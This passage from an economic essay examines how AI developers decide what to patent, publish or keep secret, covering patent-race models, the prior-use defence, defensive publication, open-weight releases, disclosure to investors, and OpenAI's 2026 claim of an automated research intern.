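In the main version of the model, a firm that finds the new technology can patent it and offer its rival a licence. If the rival accepts, both firms develop the product at the fast rate, which shortens the race and reduces their costs. The leader sets the highest fee the rival will accept. But the patent reveals that the leader has the technology, so a rival that refuses the licence knows it should fall back. That knowledge makes refusing more attractive, which lowers the fee the leader can charge.

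A leader that hides the technology risks the rival finding it independently and patenting it. The leader can then appeal on the grounds that it made the discovery first. The appeal succeeds with probability β, in which case both firms may use the technology freely. If the appeal fails, the leader has to pay the rival for a licence.

Suppose the rival is searching and would patent the technology as soon as it found it. Kim and Poggi show that the leader should patent first if

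licence fee / payoff after licensing > λH / (λH + μ(2 − β)).

The payoff after licensing is what each firm expects, before the fee, once both have the technology. If appeals always succeed, β is 1 and the right-hand side is 5/7, or about 0.714. The table compares two prizes when research costs each firm 1 per year.

| | Prize of 4 | Prize of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff after licensing, before the fee | 1.9 | 4.9 |
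| Rival's payoff if it refuses the licence | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Licence fee | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Fee divided by payoff after licensing | 0.737 | 0.694 |
| Leader expects if it patents and licenses | 3.30 | 8.30 |
| Leader expects if it hides the technology | 3.26 | 8.40 |

The leader should patent the technology when the prize is 4 and hide it when the prize is 10. Hiding raises the leader's expected share of the prize by 1/42, because the rival then has a one in seven chance of winning, rather than getting a sixth of the prize through negotiation. But licensing shortens the race, which saves the leader about 0.14 in costs compared with hiding, regardless of the prize. Hiding is therefore better only when the prize is above 5.8, and even at a prize of 10, hiding gains the leader only about 1%.

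This calculation assumes that the rival would patent the technology at once. Both firms will hide it only if each also prefers secrecy when the other is secretive. Facing a secretive rival, a firm has less reason to patent, because the rival may already have the technology and appeal the patent. But keeping the secret is also worth less, because the rival may no longer be on the slower path.

If appeals always succeed, there is an equilibrium in which both firms hide the technology for any prize above 5.8, including the prize of 10. If appeals succeed 95% of the time, firms patent when the prize is below about 7.3, and both hide the technology only when the prize is above about 11. Between those prizes, Kim and Poggi expect firms to patent some of the time. In this example, an equilibrium in which both firms always hide the technology is impossible if appeals succeed less than about 89% of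 the time.

### Large prizes and slower innovation

A larger prize can slow innovation. If the prize is too small, nobody enters the race. With a medium prize, firms search for the new technology and license it to rivals, but with a very large prize they keep the technology to themselves. According to Kim and Poggi, large final rewards can also lead firms to withhold intermediate results in a 2023 model by Chatterjee and colleagues, though rivals in that model can copy whatever a firm discloses.

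In the example, the product takes about 18 weeks on average if firms share the technology and 22 weeks if both hide it. Almost all of the delay occurs because only one firm has the technology at first. The follower not knowing about the leader's success adds less than two days.

Patents do not always prevent wasted work. *Protecting Intermediate Innovations When Ideas Are Scarce* (2026) describes how patenting an intermediate innovation can attract competitors to the final stage, because they learn from the patent that there is something worth developing. They may then duplicate each other's research. This danger does not arise in Kim and Poggi's model, where both firms already know what product they want to make.

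In the model, the size of the prize matters only relative to the cost of research. AI developers spend enormous amounts on chips and staff, so even a profit of hundreds of billions of dollars would not necessarily be a large prize by this measure.

### The prior-use defence

The appeal in the model represents the prior-use defence, a legal right to keep using a technology that one was already using in secret before someone else patented it. The stronger this right is, the safer it is to keep a discovery secret. In the example, if the defence succeeds no more than 75% of the time, the leader should patent the technology no matter how large the prize is.

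The prior-use defence appears to be much weaker in the United States. Until 2011, an earlier inventor there could often defeat a later inventor's patent. Congress then gave priority to the first inventor to file an application, and created a broader prior-use defence for companies already using the invention. *Where Are All the Prior Users in Patent Cases?* (Lemley, 2024) found only four court decisions in the next thirteen years that considered the substance of this defence. Only one applied it, when the court refused to make a company stop selling its product while the case awaited trial.

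Lemley considers several explanations, such as the difficulty of discovering what competitors do in secret, but mainly blames the limits Congress put on the defence. A company must have used the invention commercially for more than a year before the other party applied for a patent. It must prove its defence with clear and convincing evidence, and its earlier use must match the patent exactly. The law also restricts transferring the right to a new owner and using it at new sites. Other countries have fewer restrictions, and a study for the US patent office counted 90 judgments on prior use in Japan alone.

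The one-year rule would be a particular problem for AI developers. A company that began using a new research tool in March could not rely on the defence if a rival applied for a patent on it that September. In the model, a defence this weak should lead American developers to patent their research tools and license them to each other.

Patents rarely stop rivals from using an AI developer's methods. Google holds a patent on the transformer, but OpenAI and others have built their models on that design, and there is no public sign that they pay Google for it. A patent on a method for training models or organising research agents would also be hard to enforce, because a rival could use the method inside its own data centres without the owner finding out. The patent application would also explain the method to everyone. The version of the model without patents is therefore a better guide to AI.

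### When there is no licence to sell

Without a patent, the leader can still announce that it has the new technology, but it can't charge the follower for using it. With a prize of 10, the leader's expected payoff is 8.17 if the follower learns of the technology and falls back, and 8.40 if the follower doesn't know and keeps searching. The leader now does better by hiding the technology whatever the size of the prize, because it gives up no licence fee.

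However, concealment never raises the leader's chance of winning by more than about five percentage points, whatever the speeds of the old technology, the search and the new technology. This is because the follower must find searching attractive enough to start but unattractive enough to stop once it learns the truth, so the difference between its two options cannot be very large.

A larger prize still makes secrecy more likely if announcing the technology has other benefits. Suppose an announcement brings the leader investment and recruits worth 0.5, or half a year's research costs. With a prize of 10, concealment is worth about 0.23, so the leader should announce the technology, but with a prize of 100, concealment is worth about 2.4, so the leader should keep it secret.

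These figures leave out the knowledge spillover. A leader that fears the follower will copy its technology has more reason to keep it secret, and that reason would remain even if the follower had nothing to gain from falling back.

### Would an AI developer fall back?

Kim and Poggi's argument works only if the follower has a better option once it knows it is behind. An AI developer in that position could move people from building research tools to finishing its next model with the tools it already has. This makes sense if the next model matters most, but less sense if the tools will also help with later models.

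Suppose the winner of the race collects its prize and a second identical race begins, with each firm keeping the technology it has. A follower that uses the old technology in both races wins 0.33 prizes on average. Searching for the new technology during the first race raises this to 0.40, because the follower may find it in time for the second. The follower should therefore keep searching even if it knows it is behind, so the leader gains nothing by hiding its lead. AI developers expect to release many more models, which gives them a strong reason to keep improving their research tools.

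The follower's alternative to searching might also be better than the one in the model. The follower can buy coding agents from a competitor or run an open-weight model, and these may speed up ordinary development. In the original example, if ordinary development took less than about ten months instead of a year, neither firm would search for the new technology, so the leader's secrecy could not keep its rival searching.

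Rivals must also be unsure whether the leader has the technology. In the example, the follower falls back if it remains at least 60% confident that the leader has it. The main AI developers already know that their competitors automate research, so keeping quiet about the general practice would mislead few of them.

Concealment is more useful when the result is a particular technique. Suppose two developers are each looking for a way to let AI agents prepare the training data for their next model, and one succeeds. If the other found out, it might stop looking, use its existing method and release its model three months sooner. If it keeps looking because it doesn't know, the successful developer has more time alone on the market. This works only if the rival considers the technique important enough to delay its model, but not so important that it would still want the technique after losing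 the race to find it.

### Launching without warning

A company can also keep a rival on a slower path by avoiding tests that might alert it. *Strategic Information Asceticism* (2026) describes firms that avoid gathering valuable information because competitors might obtain it too. Allenbach and Zeckhauser suggest in the paper that OpenAI released ChatGPT suddenly, instead of testing it more extensively, to prevent competitors from responding early. In their account, Apple tightly limited outside testing of the first iPhone for the same reason.

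Google's emergency response to ChatGPT shows what OpenAI stood to gain from surprise. But OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a free research preview and asked users for feedback, so it may not have thought much about competitors when deciding how to release it.

In *Competitive Exposure and Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Gans, 2026), an entrepreneur can test a venture publicly or quietly. Quiet testing delays competition without preventing it. If public tests are also better at identifying bad ventures, quiet testing makes the entrepreneur more likely to launch one. Gans finds that entrepreneurs may still choose less visible tests as they become more confident, because they worry less about failure and more about losing their lead. An AI developer that is sure of its new research tool might similarly keep outside experts away from it and miss a fault they would have found.

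### Hiding failures

A developer can also leave a rival on a slower path by hiding what did not work, because the rival may then spend money on the same failed approach. The drug industry is a good place to measure this, because companies usually disclose when they abandon a project and their competitors can respond.

In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) studied 10,639 projects that entered phase II clinical trials between 1997 and 2014. These trials are usually the first major test of whether a drug works in patients. Krieger compared how often companies ended a project in the six months after a competitor's failure with how often they ended similar projects at other times.

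| The competitor's failed drug | Change in the rate at which companies ended their own project |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | Up 109% |
| Different disease, same mechanism | Up 17% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | Almost none |

Krieger found that when a competitor drops out, the bad news about the technology discourages a company more than having one fewer rival for the same patients encourages it. For example, after Incyte announced in 2018 that its cancer drug had failed, NewLink Genetics stopped a trial of a similar drug. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of its own version, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

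Krieger roughly estimates that companies would have spent over two billion dollars more on phase II trials if they had not learned from each other's failures. Krieger found no rise in cancellations before the competitors' announcements, which makes it less likely that similar projects were failing at the same time for independent reasons. The main result also held up in several other checks.

Companies responded less to a competitor's failure when they had better evidence of their own. Krieger found no clear response among projects in phase III, the final stage of trials, when a competitor failed in phase II. An AI developer that has already tested an idea at large scale would similarly learn little from a competitor's small failed experiment.

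An AI developer does not have to register its experiments, so it can usually abandon a line of research without telling anyone. A rival that spends a tenth of its research capacity on the same idea for three months before giving up loses the equivalent of about nine days of research. Ten such dead ends would set it back three months, about as long as the best open-weight model lags behind the frontier. If the leader disclosed these dead ends, the rival's researchers could work on more promising ideas instead, including those the leader is pursuing.

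But a failure in AI research is often less informative than a failed drug trial, because a software error or poor settings can make a good idea fail. For instance, a competitor that abandoned the training technique SDPO because Claude Fable 5.1 had failed to rebuild it would have made a mistake. The most useful failures to hide are therefore probably those from expensive, careful experiments, which a rival could not easily dismiss.

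### Does publishing failures help everyone?

Companies that publish their failures can benefit society by stopping others from repeating them. *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2021) shows why competition can remove this benefit. In its model, firms consider investing in the same risky project, and only the first to invest can profit. While they wait, each firm may discover that the project is bad.

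If firms hide the fatal problems they discover, a firm that is about to invest can't tell whether its rivals are still gathering evidence or have found such a problem and left. This creates a winner's curse, in which being the first to invest is a bad sign, so firms wait longer. If failures are public, firms learn faster and no longer have this worry, but they also rush to invest.

Suppose two firms each think a project has an even chance of being good. Investing costs 0.7 and a good project returns 1. If the project is bad, each firm takes fifteen months on average to find out. Both firms are ready to invest after about six months if failures are public, but neither invests for nearly thirteen months if failures are hidden. In both cases they invest in 43% of bad projects and expect no profit, because competition makes them invest as soon as they expect to break even.

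Publishing failures makes projects go ahead sooner but does not change the share of bad projects that go ahead. The earlier timing can lower welfare if a failed investment harms society more than it harms the investor. A drug company, for instance, does not bear all the harm from side effects. The earlier timing raises welfare if society gains more from a successful project than the firm does.

The later version of the paper, *Information disclosure in preemption races* (2025), considers firms that disclose different amounts. In its example, if one firm publishes all its failures and the other publishes none, the secretive firm expects to earn about 0.09 and the open firm nothing. The secretive firm learns from both sets of results and can wait to invest until it is more confident, because its rival knows less and is in no hurry. Bobtcheff and colleagues find that forcing both firms to disclose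 more can lower their combined profits when competition is severe, but can raise them when the loser also earns something.

A developer that publishes its failed AI experiments while its rivals hide theirs would be in the open firm's position. Bobtcheff and colleagues also assume that a firm cannot invent a failure. If rivals had no way to check, a developer could falsely tell them that a promising approach had failed, so they would have no reason to believe even a true report.

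## Defensive publication

A firm can publish an intermediate result to stop a rival from patenting an invention that builds on it, a practice called defensive publication. The disclosures described so far work by changing what a rival knows or believes, but a defensive publication can limit what the rival is able to patent even if the rival never reads it.

### How a publication blocks a patent

A patent office compares each application with the prior art, which is everything already public. The invention has to be new and more than an obvious step beyond the prior art. Parchomovsky (2000), in *Publish or Perish*, gives the example of two firms designing a computer chip. Firm A's design is 10% faster than the best existing chip, which is enough of an improvement for a patent. Firm B's is only 5% faster, which is not enough. If B publishes its design, A's chip is less than 5% faster than the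 best public design. If that is too small an improvement for a patent, B remains free to make a similar chip.

Parchomovsky models this as a dice game. Each firm pays $1 for a roll that is equally likely to add one or four steps to its research, and can then pay $1 for a second roll. A patent requires six steps beyond the prior art and is worth $20, so a firm needs two fours. If a rival's publication blocks the patent, each firm earns $8.

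Suppose A's first roll is a four and B's is a one. B can reach five steps at most, so it cannot get a patent and would quit if it could not publish. But if B rolls a four and publishes its five steps, A's best result of eight is only three steps above the prior art. There is a one in four chance that A reaches eight and B reaches five, so B's second roll brings in $2 on average and costs $1. A's expected gain from its own second roll falls from $9 to $6.

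### When the leader publishes

Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, doubt that followers often gain from publishing. A follower's best opportunity to block a patent comes early in the race, when it may still win the patent itself, so it should publish only if it has little chance of overtaking the leader.

They find a better case for the leader to publish. Suppose a patent is worth 100, and a follower has a 35% chance of winning it but must spend 30 to continue. The follower expects to gain 5, so it stays. If the leader publishes enough to narrow the patent and cut its value to 80, the follower's chance is worth only 28, so the follower quits. The leader can then expect the whole 80, instead of a 65% chance of 100. The publication may also discourage the follower by showing how far ahead the leader is.

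*Disclosure And Investment As Strategies In The Patent Race* (Baker, Lichtman and Mezzetti, 2000) explains why a firm might publish even though it wants the patent. Publication raises the standard that the final invention has to meet, which makes the race longer. The longer race gives a follower time to catch up, but it may also help a leader by costing the follower more than it is willing to spend.

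### A race with a rising bar

In Bar (2006), *Defensive Publications in an R&D Race*, a firm publishes when it is behind and its rival is close to winning. Publication sets both firms back, but it gives the follower a better chance of catching up.

For example, suppose a patent requires four steps above the prior art. B has made one step and needs three more. Each firm is equally likely to make the next step. If B publishes its step, the prior art rises by one, and both firms need one step more than before. The table shows B's chance of winning, assuming neither firm publishes again.

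| Steps A still needs | B keeps quiet | B publishes its step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 19% |
| 2 | 31% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |

When A needs only one more step, publication doubles A's remaining distance but increases B's by only a third. It also doubles the expected length of the race, from 1.75 steps to 3.5, so B has to be patient. Here B gains from publishing as long as the patent loses less than about 22% of its value in the time each step takes. If A needs two more steps, the limit is about 6%. This agrees with Bar's finding that firms publish more when they are more patient, and also when they are more likely to succeed, since an extra step then takes less time.

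### Helping others, bargaining and filing early

Anyone can use what a firm publishes. Parchomovsky acknowledges that a firm may earn much less than the $8 in his example if publication lets other companies into the market. But the leader may learn nothing, because it has already passed the stage that the follower describes. The follower can also publish very little. If a patent requires ten steps and the leader has made exactly ten, publishing a single step is enough to block the patent.

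The public gets access to the result without a monopoly, which Parchomovsky considers valuable in fields that depend on basic research, such as biotechnology. But inventors have less to gain from finishing first. Hopenhayn and Squintani cite Baker and Mezzetti's later version of the model as a reason firms may disclose more than is good for society.

A follower could instead ask for money, or a cheap licence, in return for not publishing. In the dice game, suppose A has reached eight steps and B has reached five. If B publishes, each gets $8, while a patent is worth $20 to A. Both are better off if A pays B between $8 and $12 not to publish.

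Parchomovsky expects such deals to be rare, because a leader can't easily tell real threats from bluffs and paying one firm would attract demands from others. He compares the problem to selling an idea, where the buyer has to see the idea before paying for it and, having seen it, no longer needs to pay. Lichtman and colleagues reply that the follower has nothing to lose by showing its article to the leader, since it was about to publish anyway. If the two firms agree on a price, the follower can destroy the article. A leader might still worry that the follower would ask for more money later.

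The leader can also protect itself by filing a patent application early. *Guidance for reconciling patent rights and disclosure of findings at scientific meetings* recommends a provisional application, which secures an early US filing date before the inventor has decided exactly what to claim. It adds that publishing in detail after filing does not harm the application and may block competitors' later applications. But to file, the leader has to know enough to describe an invention that works, whereas the follower can publish a partial result. Parchomovsky also describes a "double preemption", in which the expected winner publishes first to protect itself from a rival's publication.

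### The rules in the United States and Europe

Before the 2011 switch to a first-to-file rule, American law protected leaders from late publications by followers. Work published after the invention often couldn't block the first inventor's patent if the inventor applied within a year of the publication. This was one reason Lichtman and colleagues thought followers would rarely succeed by publishing. Parchomovsky had predicted that the switch would help those who publish.

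The law firm Marshall Gerstein (2014) illustrates the new rule with two makers of carrot juicers, Hare and Tortoise. Hare invents a juicer first. Tortoise independently invents the same one and describes it in a brochure on 11 March 2013. Hare applies for a patent five days later and fails because of the brochure. Tortoise can still obtain a patent if it applies by 11 March 2014, because American law gives inventors a one-year grace period after they publish their own inventions.

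Masur and Ouellette (2024) explain in *Real-World Prior Art* that there is an exception for an inventor who discloses publicly first: another inventor's later disclosure may not count against that inventor. A leader can therefore still use Parchomovsky's double preemption if it files within the year.

The grace year gives a follower another advantage in the race above. If A needs one more step when B publishes, the publication raises that to two. If B can finish and file within a year of publishing, its own publication does not count against it, so B still needs only three steps. B's chance of winning is then 31% instead of 19%.

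European law is stricter. Under the European Patent Convention, anything available to the public before the filing date counts as prior art, including the applicant's own papers and talks. The convention has no general grace period, only narrow exceptions, such as when someone abuses the applicant's trust and leaks the invention in the six months before filing. A company that wants a European patent should therefore file before it publishes.

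In both places, a publication shows that an invention is not new only if it contains enough detail for a skilled reader to carry out the invention. In the United States, a single document must also contain every part of the invention. Making an invention obvious is easier, because a patent examiner can combine several documents. A firm that publishes one missing piece may therefore block a patent without knowing how to build the whole invention, but the examiner needs a reason to combine the documents.

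The publication does not have to be prominent. An American court accepted as prior art a doctoral dissertation that a German university library had catalogued and indexed. Lichtman and colleagues note that a follower may prefer an obscure publication, which blocks the leader's patent without alerting the leader, but a leader trying to discourage followers wants them to see what it publishes.

### Firms that publish defensively

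For forty years, until 1998, IBM published its *Technical Disclosure Bulletin*, which described inventions it had chosen not to patent. Baker and colleagues report evidence that IBM also used disclosure in the ways their model describes. According to a study that Sokol posted online, IBM also disclosed more when the government enforced competition law more strongly, because patents could then cause it legal trouble. IBM disclosed even some high-quality inventions, though it earned less from disclosing than from patenting.

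Companies other than IBM also use defensive publication. Henkel and Pangerl (2008) conducted 56 interviews, including with most of the industrial companies in Germany's main share index. They found that 70% of the companies in their sample did so, for up to a third of their inventions. Many did this by filing patent applications, because a patent office publishes most applications even if the applicant later abandons them.

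The change in American law provides a more direct test of whether followers do this. According to *Strategic Scientific Disclosure* (2024), after the change companies applied for fewer patents in technologies where they lagged behind their peers and published more scientific papers in those areas, as one would expect from Parchomovsky's argument. Companies also publish to attract researchers, but this would not easily explain why the increase came in the areas where they were behind.

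However, most patents do not come out of a close race. Thompson and Kuhn estimate that 10 to 11% do, although their method misses races that one firm won easily. They found no sign that winning a single patent race changed a firm's overall profits or research spending. A firm with hundreds of patents may have little reason to give up a good result to block a single patent.

### Patents held by AI developers

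In theory, an AI developer that keeps its training methods secret has strong reason to fear a rival's patent. Masur and Ouellette explain that a company that secretly uses an invention commercially generally loses the right to patent it after a year. But the secret use does not stop an independent inventor from patenting the same thing, and the American prior-use defence is weak. Publishing the method would remove this danger.

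OpenAI, however, seems to rely mainly on secrecy for its recent training methods. PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) counted 69 groups of related patents and applications, of which OpenAI had filed 49 itself and acquired the rest. PatentVest found none on the architecture of OpenAI's models, on pre-training or on methods for making models behave as intended. Most cover products, such as ChatGPT's editing tools, though PatentVest also lists a small set on training, scaling and safety, and another on coordinating teams of AI agents. The count misses most applications from the previous eighteen months, which were still secret.

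One OpenAI patent, which it applied for in April 2023, does protect a training method. The method trains a small model to recognise which key presses and mouse movements produced the changes in a video, then uses that model to label many other videos. A second model learns from those labelled videos how to operate a computer. OpenAI had described a very similar method in a June 2022 paper about teaching a model to play Minecraft, so it appears to have relied on the one-year US grace period. In Europe, the paper would have counted as prior art against the application.

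Anthropic owned about seventeen groups of patents and had filed only about one itself, for an agent that uses a computer. It acquired the others, and the oldest came from IBM.

OpenAI has also created prior art by publishing methods it did not patent, including its work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. Those papers now prevent anyone from patenting what they describe. OpenAI may not have published them for that purpose, since it was a research laboratory with few products at the time and published much of its work.

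OpenAI does not appear to have sued a rival over a training method. IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) noted that OpenAI had obtained some patents in only nine or ten months, and suggested that it might want to enforce them or use them in negotiations. In October 2024 OpenAI promised to use its patents only defensively. Its *Our approach to patents* (2025) excludes from this promise anyone who brings a claim against the company, helps someone else do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users".

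That last exception could cover a great deal, and MBHB's *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024) considers the promise weak for this reason. Taking OpenAI's customers harms the company in an ordinary commercial sense, though a court might read the words more narrowly. In Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge*, the law professor doubts whether the promise has legal force and points out that OpenAI could still sue over copyright, trade secrets or broken contracts. Courts have little experience with such promises. According to *OpenAI’s patent pledge*, a British case between Moderna and Pfizer was the first in which a court examined how to interpret and enforce one.

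Google made a narrower pledge in 2013, promising not to sue people for using certain listed patents in open-source software unless they attack Google first. The pledge would not normally protect a competitor's private training software.

Publishing to block rivals' patents achieves little if rivals rarely enforce them. In the dice game, publication is worth $8 to B because A's patent would shut B out of the market completely. If there were only a 5% chance that A would obtain a patent and enforce it, publication would be worth $0.40, and a little help to other competitors could outweigh that. AI developers may still want some protection from companies that buy patents to sue over them. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) thought OpenAI might be preparing for such lawsuits.

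### AI-written prior art

Research automation may make defensive publication easier. A developer could ask a model to describe thousands of variations on a training technique and publish them all. If the developer had not tested these ideas, publishing them would reveal little about its own research, but some might still block a rival's patent.

In April 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO, 2024) asked the public how AI affects prior art. One question was whether people should have to disclose that a document they submit is AI-generated (Woutersen, 2024, *USPTO requests input on AI's impact on patentability*). Loeb & Loeb's *Will AI-Generated Prior Art Ruin the Patent System?* (2024) describes the worry that AI could fill vast databases with documents that no person has read, most of them nonsense. Such a database could still cause trouble for applicants, because US examiners presume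 that an invention described in a publication works, and the applicant has to show that it does not.

The USPTO wanted the replies to help it decide whether to issue further guidance, but it appears not to have settled the question since. Its November 2025 guidance concerns inventors instead. *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)* (Garg and Chagoya Cortés, 2026) explains that an inventor must be a person who conceived the invention, and that AI can only assist.

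If a developer's AI agents devise a training technique and no person conceives it, the developer has no valid claim to a patent. Lemley, quoted in ETCentric's *Patent Office Updates Guidelines for Inventions Created by AI*, suspects that applicants will lie about who made such inventions, and that their patents will run into trouble in court. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026) advises companies to prepare their applications for judges, who may be stricter than the patent office. As AI does more research alone, a developer has fewer valid patents to fear from its rivals and less need to publish for protection.

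### Releasing a model to reduce the leader's revenue

A follower in an AI race can weaken the leader's position without relying on patent law by giving away a model that competes with the leader's product. Suppose a customer values a month of work from the leader's model at 10 and from the follower's at 8. If the follower charges 5, the customer gains 3 by choosing it, so the leader can charge up to 7. If the follower releases the model's weights and the customer can run it at a cost of 1, the customer gains 7, so the leader can charge no more than 3.

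This resembles Bar's race, because the leader can charge only for its improvement on what everyone already has. The follower also gives up its own sales, but these may be small if most customers prefer the leader's model. A company that earns its money elsewhere loses even less. Amazon, for example, can rent out computers to customers who want to run a free model.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave similar commercial reasons in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that releasing the Llama models would not undercut Meta's revenue because its business did not rely on selling access to models. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, as Meta had depended on Apple's rules for its phone apps. A free alternative would reduce OpenAI's income if customers adopted it, but he did not give this as a reason. A year later he cited safety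 in writing that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when technology changes quickly, and that DeepSeek lost little by publishing. He put more weight on attracting talented people and gaining their respect than on harming competitors. These reasons fit a company that is behind its competitors, but they do not show that DeepSeek chose openness because it was behind.

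A published method remains prior art permanently, but a released model also limits the leader's prices only until the leader improves its own model. In the example, a new model worth 14 to the customer would let the leader charge up to 7 again. A leader with a large lead in research automation can restore its prices sooner, while the best open-weight models still take months to catch up.

The release may also hurt a company other than its intended target, as DeepSeek's free models hurt 01.AI. Customers who need the best model may keep paying for it, but a weaker developer has little to sell once a model better than its own is free.

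Releasing weights also has limited legal effect. A file of weights does not explain how the developer trained the model, so it probably would not stop a rival from patenting the training method. DeepSeek's paper on R1 could block such a patent, but it also disclosed the method to every competitor, including the leaders. A leader can keep using its best model for its own research however little it earns from selling access. A free rival model slows that research only if the leader can no longer raise enough money for chips and staff.

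## Disclosure to win investors, staff, customers and licensees

An announcement also reaches investors, recruits, customers and licensees, and a developer may want to impress them even if it would rather its rivals heard nothing. Selling ideas is difficult because, as the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962, buyers cannot value an idea until they see it, and once they have seen it they need not pay for it. A contract does not easily solve this, because a court may not be able to establish what the buyer already knew.

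AI developers avoid much of Arrow's problem by selling access to a model. A company can try Claude Code on its own software and judge the results without learning how Anthropic trained the model. The problem remains for a developer that wants to license a training method or persuade investors that unfinished research will succeed.

### Revealing enough to raise money

Bhattacharya and Ritter's *Innovation and Communication* (1983) models a research race in which a firm knows more about its prospects than its investors do. The firm can convince them that its prospects are good only by revealing knowledge that its competitors can use. It discloses part of what it knows and gets cheaper finance, but its competitors become more likely to succeed.

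Suppose a developer must raise 20 by selling shares to stay in a race for a prize of 100. Half of all developers have made an advance that gives them a 60% chance of winning, and the rest have a 40% chance. Investors who cannot tell them apart value each company at 50, so they want 40% of the shares. A developer with the advance then keeps 60% of a company worth 60, so its stake is worth 36. If it could prove its advance without helping rivals, investors would accept a third of the shares and its stake would be worth 40.

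The proof is therefore worth 4. The developer gains by disclosing if the spillover lowers its chance of winning from 60% to 57%, but loses if its chance falls to 53%. A developer that has to raise 40 can lose up to eight percentage points before disclosure leaves it worse off. A developer that funds its research from profits saves nothing on finance, so it has less reason to disclose.

The answer also depends on what investors expect. If they expect every developer with an advance to prove it, they value a silent one at only 40 and demand half its shares. A developer that has an advance but stays silent then keeps 30. Disclosing is better even if it lowers the developer's chance to 53%, because the developer still keeps 33. It would have kept 36, however, if nobody disclosed. Now that OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on automated research, a competitor that needs money may feel similar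 pressure to disclose.

### Giving away part of an idea to sell the rest

In Anton and Yao (2002), *The Sale of Ideas*, an inventor who cannot develop a product sells the idea to one of two competing firms. The inventor first tells both firms part of the idea, which they can use for free, and they then bid for the rest. Under the winning contract, the firm pays the inventor if it profits from the product, and the inventor pays a penalty if it does not.

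Suppose each firm has a 20% chance of developing the product unaided and a 60% chance with the whole idea. The product earns 100 if only one firm succeeds, and nothing if both do. If the inventor can afford a penalty of 10, the free disclosure raises each firm's chance to 40%. The winning contract then pays the inventor about 73 if the firm earns the 100. With the whole idea, that firm has a 36% chance of being the only one to succeed, so the inventor expects 20 after allowing for the penalty.

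An inventor with a weaker idea, which could raise a firm's chance of success only to 40%, could make the same disclosure by revealing everything. The inventor would then have nothing left to add after the sale. The buyer would have a 24% chance of being the only firm to succeed, and the inventor would expect to earn 10. The weaker inventor can expect the same 10 from a smaller disclosure that reveals the idea's true value, and so gains nothing by pretending to have a stronger idea.

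| Penalty the inventor can afford | Each firm's chance after the free disclosure | Inventor expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 |
| 5 | 50% | 10 |
| 10 | 40% | 20 |
| 15 | 30% | 30 |

An inventor with no money to lose has to disclose the whole idea before the firms will believe in it, while one who can afford a larger penalty needs to disclose less. An AI developer could risk its own money by charging only for tasks that its agents complete, which might persuade customers without any technical explanation.

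One form of partial disclosure that Anton and Yao mention is showing a prototype at a trade show without letting buyers take it apart. OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts similarly demonstrated an unreleased model, and probably helped rivals less than the free disclosure in the example above.

### Announcing a product before it exists

A preannouncement is a public statement about a product or capability made before it exists or is available. Gill cites a 2001 study by Bayus and colleagues, which covered 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995. Companies announced 60% of them at least six months before launch, and 22% at least a year before.

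One reason to announce early is to make customers wait. Farrell and Saloner modelled this in 1986 for products that become more useful as more people use them. Each customer who buys the established product gives the next customer a reason to choose it too, so a better product may arrive too late to catch up. An early announcement persuades some customers to wait, which leaves the established product with fewer users when the new one arrives.

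Customers may also wait because changing products is expensive. Suppose a company needs a coding tool for three years. The tool on sale is worth 10 a month to it, after paying the supplier, and a better one due in six months will be worth 14. Setting up either tool and training staff costs 150. If the company doesn't know about the better tool, it buys the current one. When the better one arrives, switching would gain only 120 over the remaining thirty months, less than the 150 it would cost, so the company keeps the tool it has. If it had known in advance, it would have waited, because waiting is worth 270 and buying immediately is worth 210. It would not have waited for a tool more than about ten months away.

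A company might also announce a date that it does not intend to meet, a practice known as vaporware. In Bayus and colleagues' model, a company can deter a rival by announcing an early launch date, which suggests that it can develop the product cheaply. The date is believable because competition authorities may punish companies that miss their announced dates, whereas without some penalty any company could name an early one.

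### OpenAI's timetable

OpenAI preannounced two research systems in October 2025. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, reported Altman's statement that the company was on track for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by 2028. OpenAI's date for the second system is March 2028.

Customers had little reason to delay a purchase, since the timetable described OpenAI's own research and the first date was almost a year away. Investors are a more likely audience. As Bellan noted, OpenAI had completed a restructuring that day that made it easier to raise capital. But companies also naturally explain their plans when they restructure.

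On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal by its own measurements. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI reported "strong progress" towards the 2028 goal.

Much of the evidence is about how heavily researchers use the agents. By mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. Before June, they had worked less in total than the humans. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

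OpenAI also found that agents succeeded more often over the year. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. These findings fit OpenAI's definition of a "research intern", though a customer who hears the term may imagine something more independent.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) notes that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and graded the result. Missing the date would have been embarrassing, but the company had a lot of freedom to decide whether it had. The 2028 goal should be easier for outsiders to judge, because a system that can do a researcher's whole job ought to produce discoveries they can examine.

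### What investors hear

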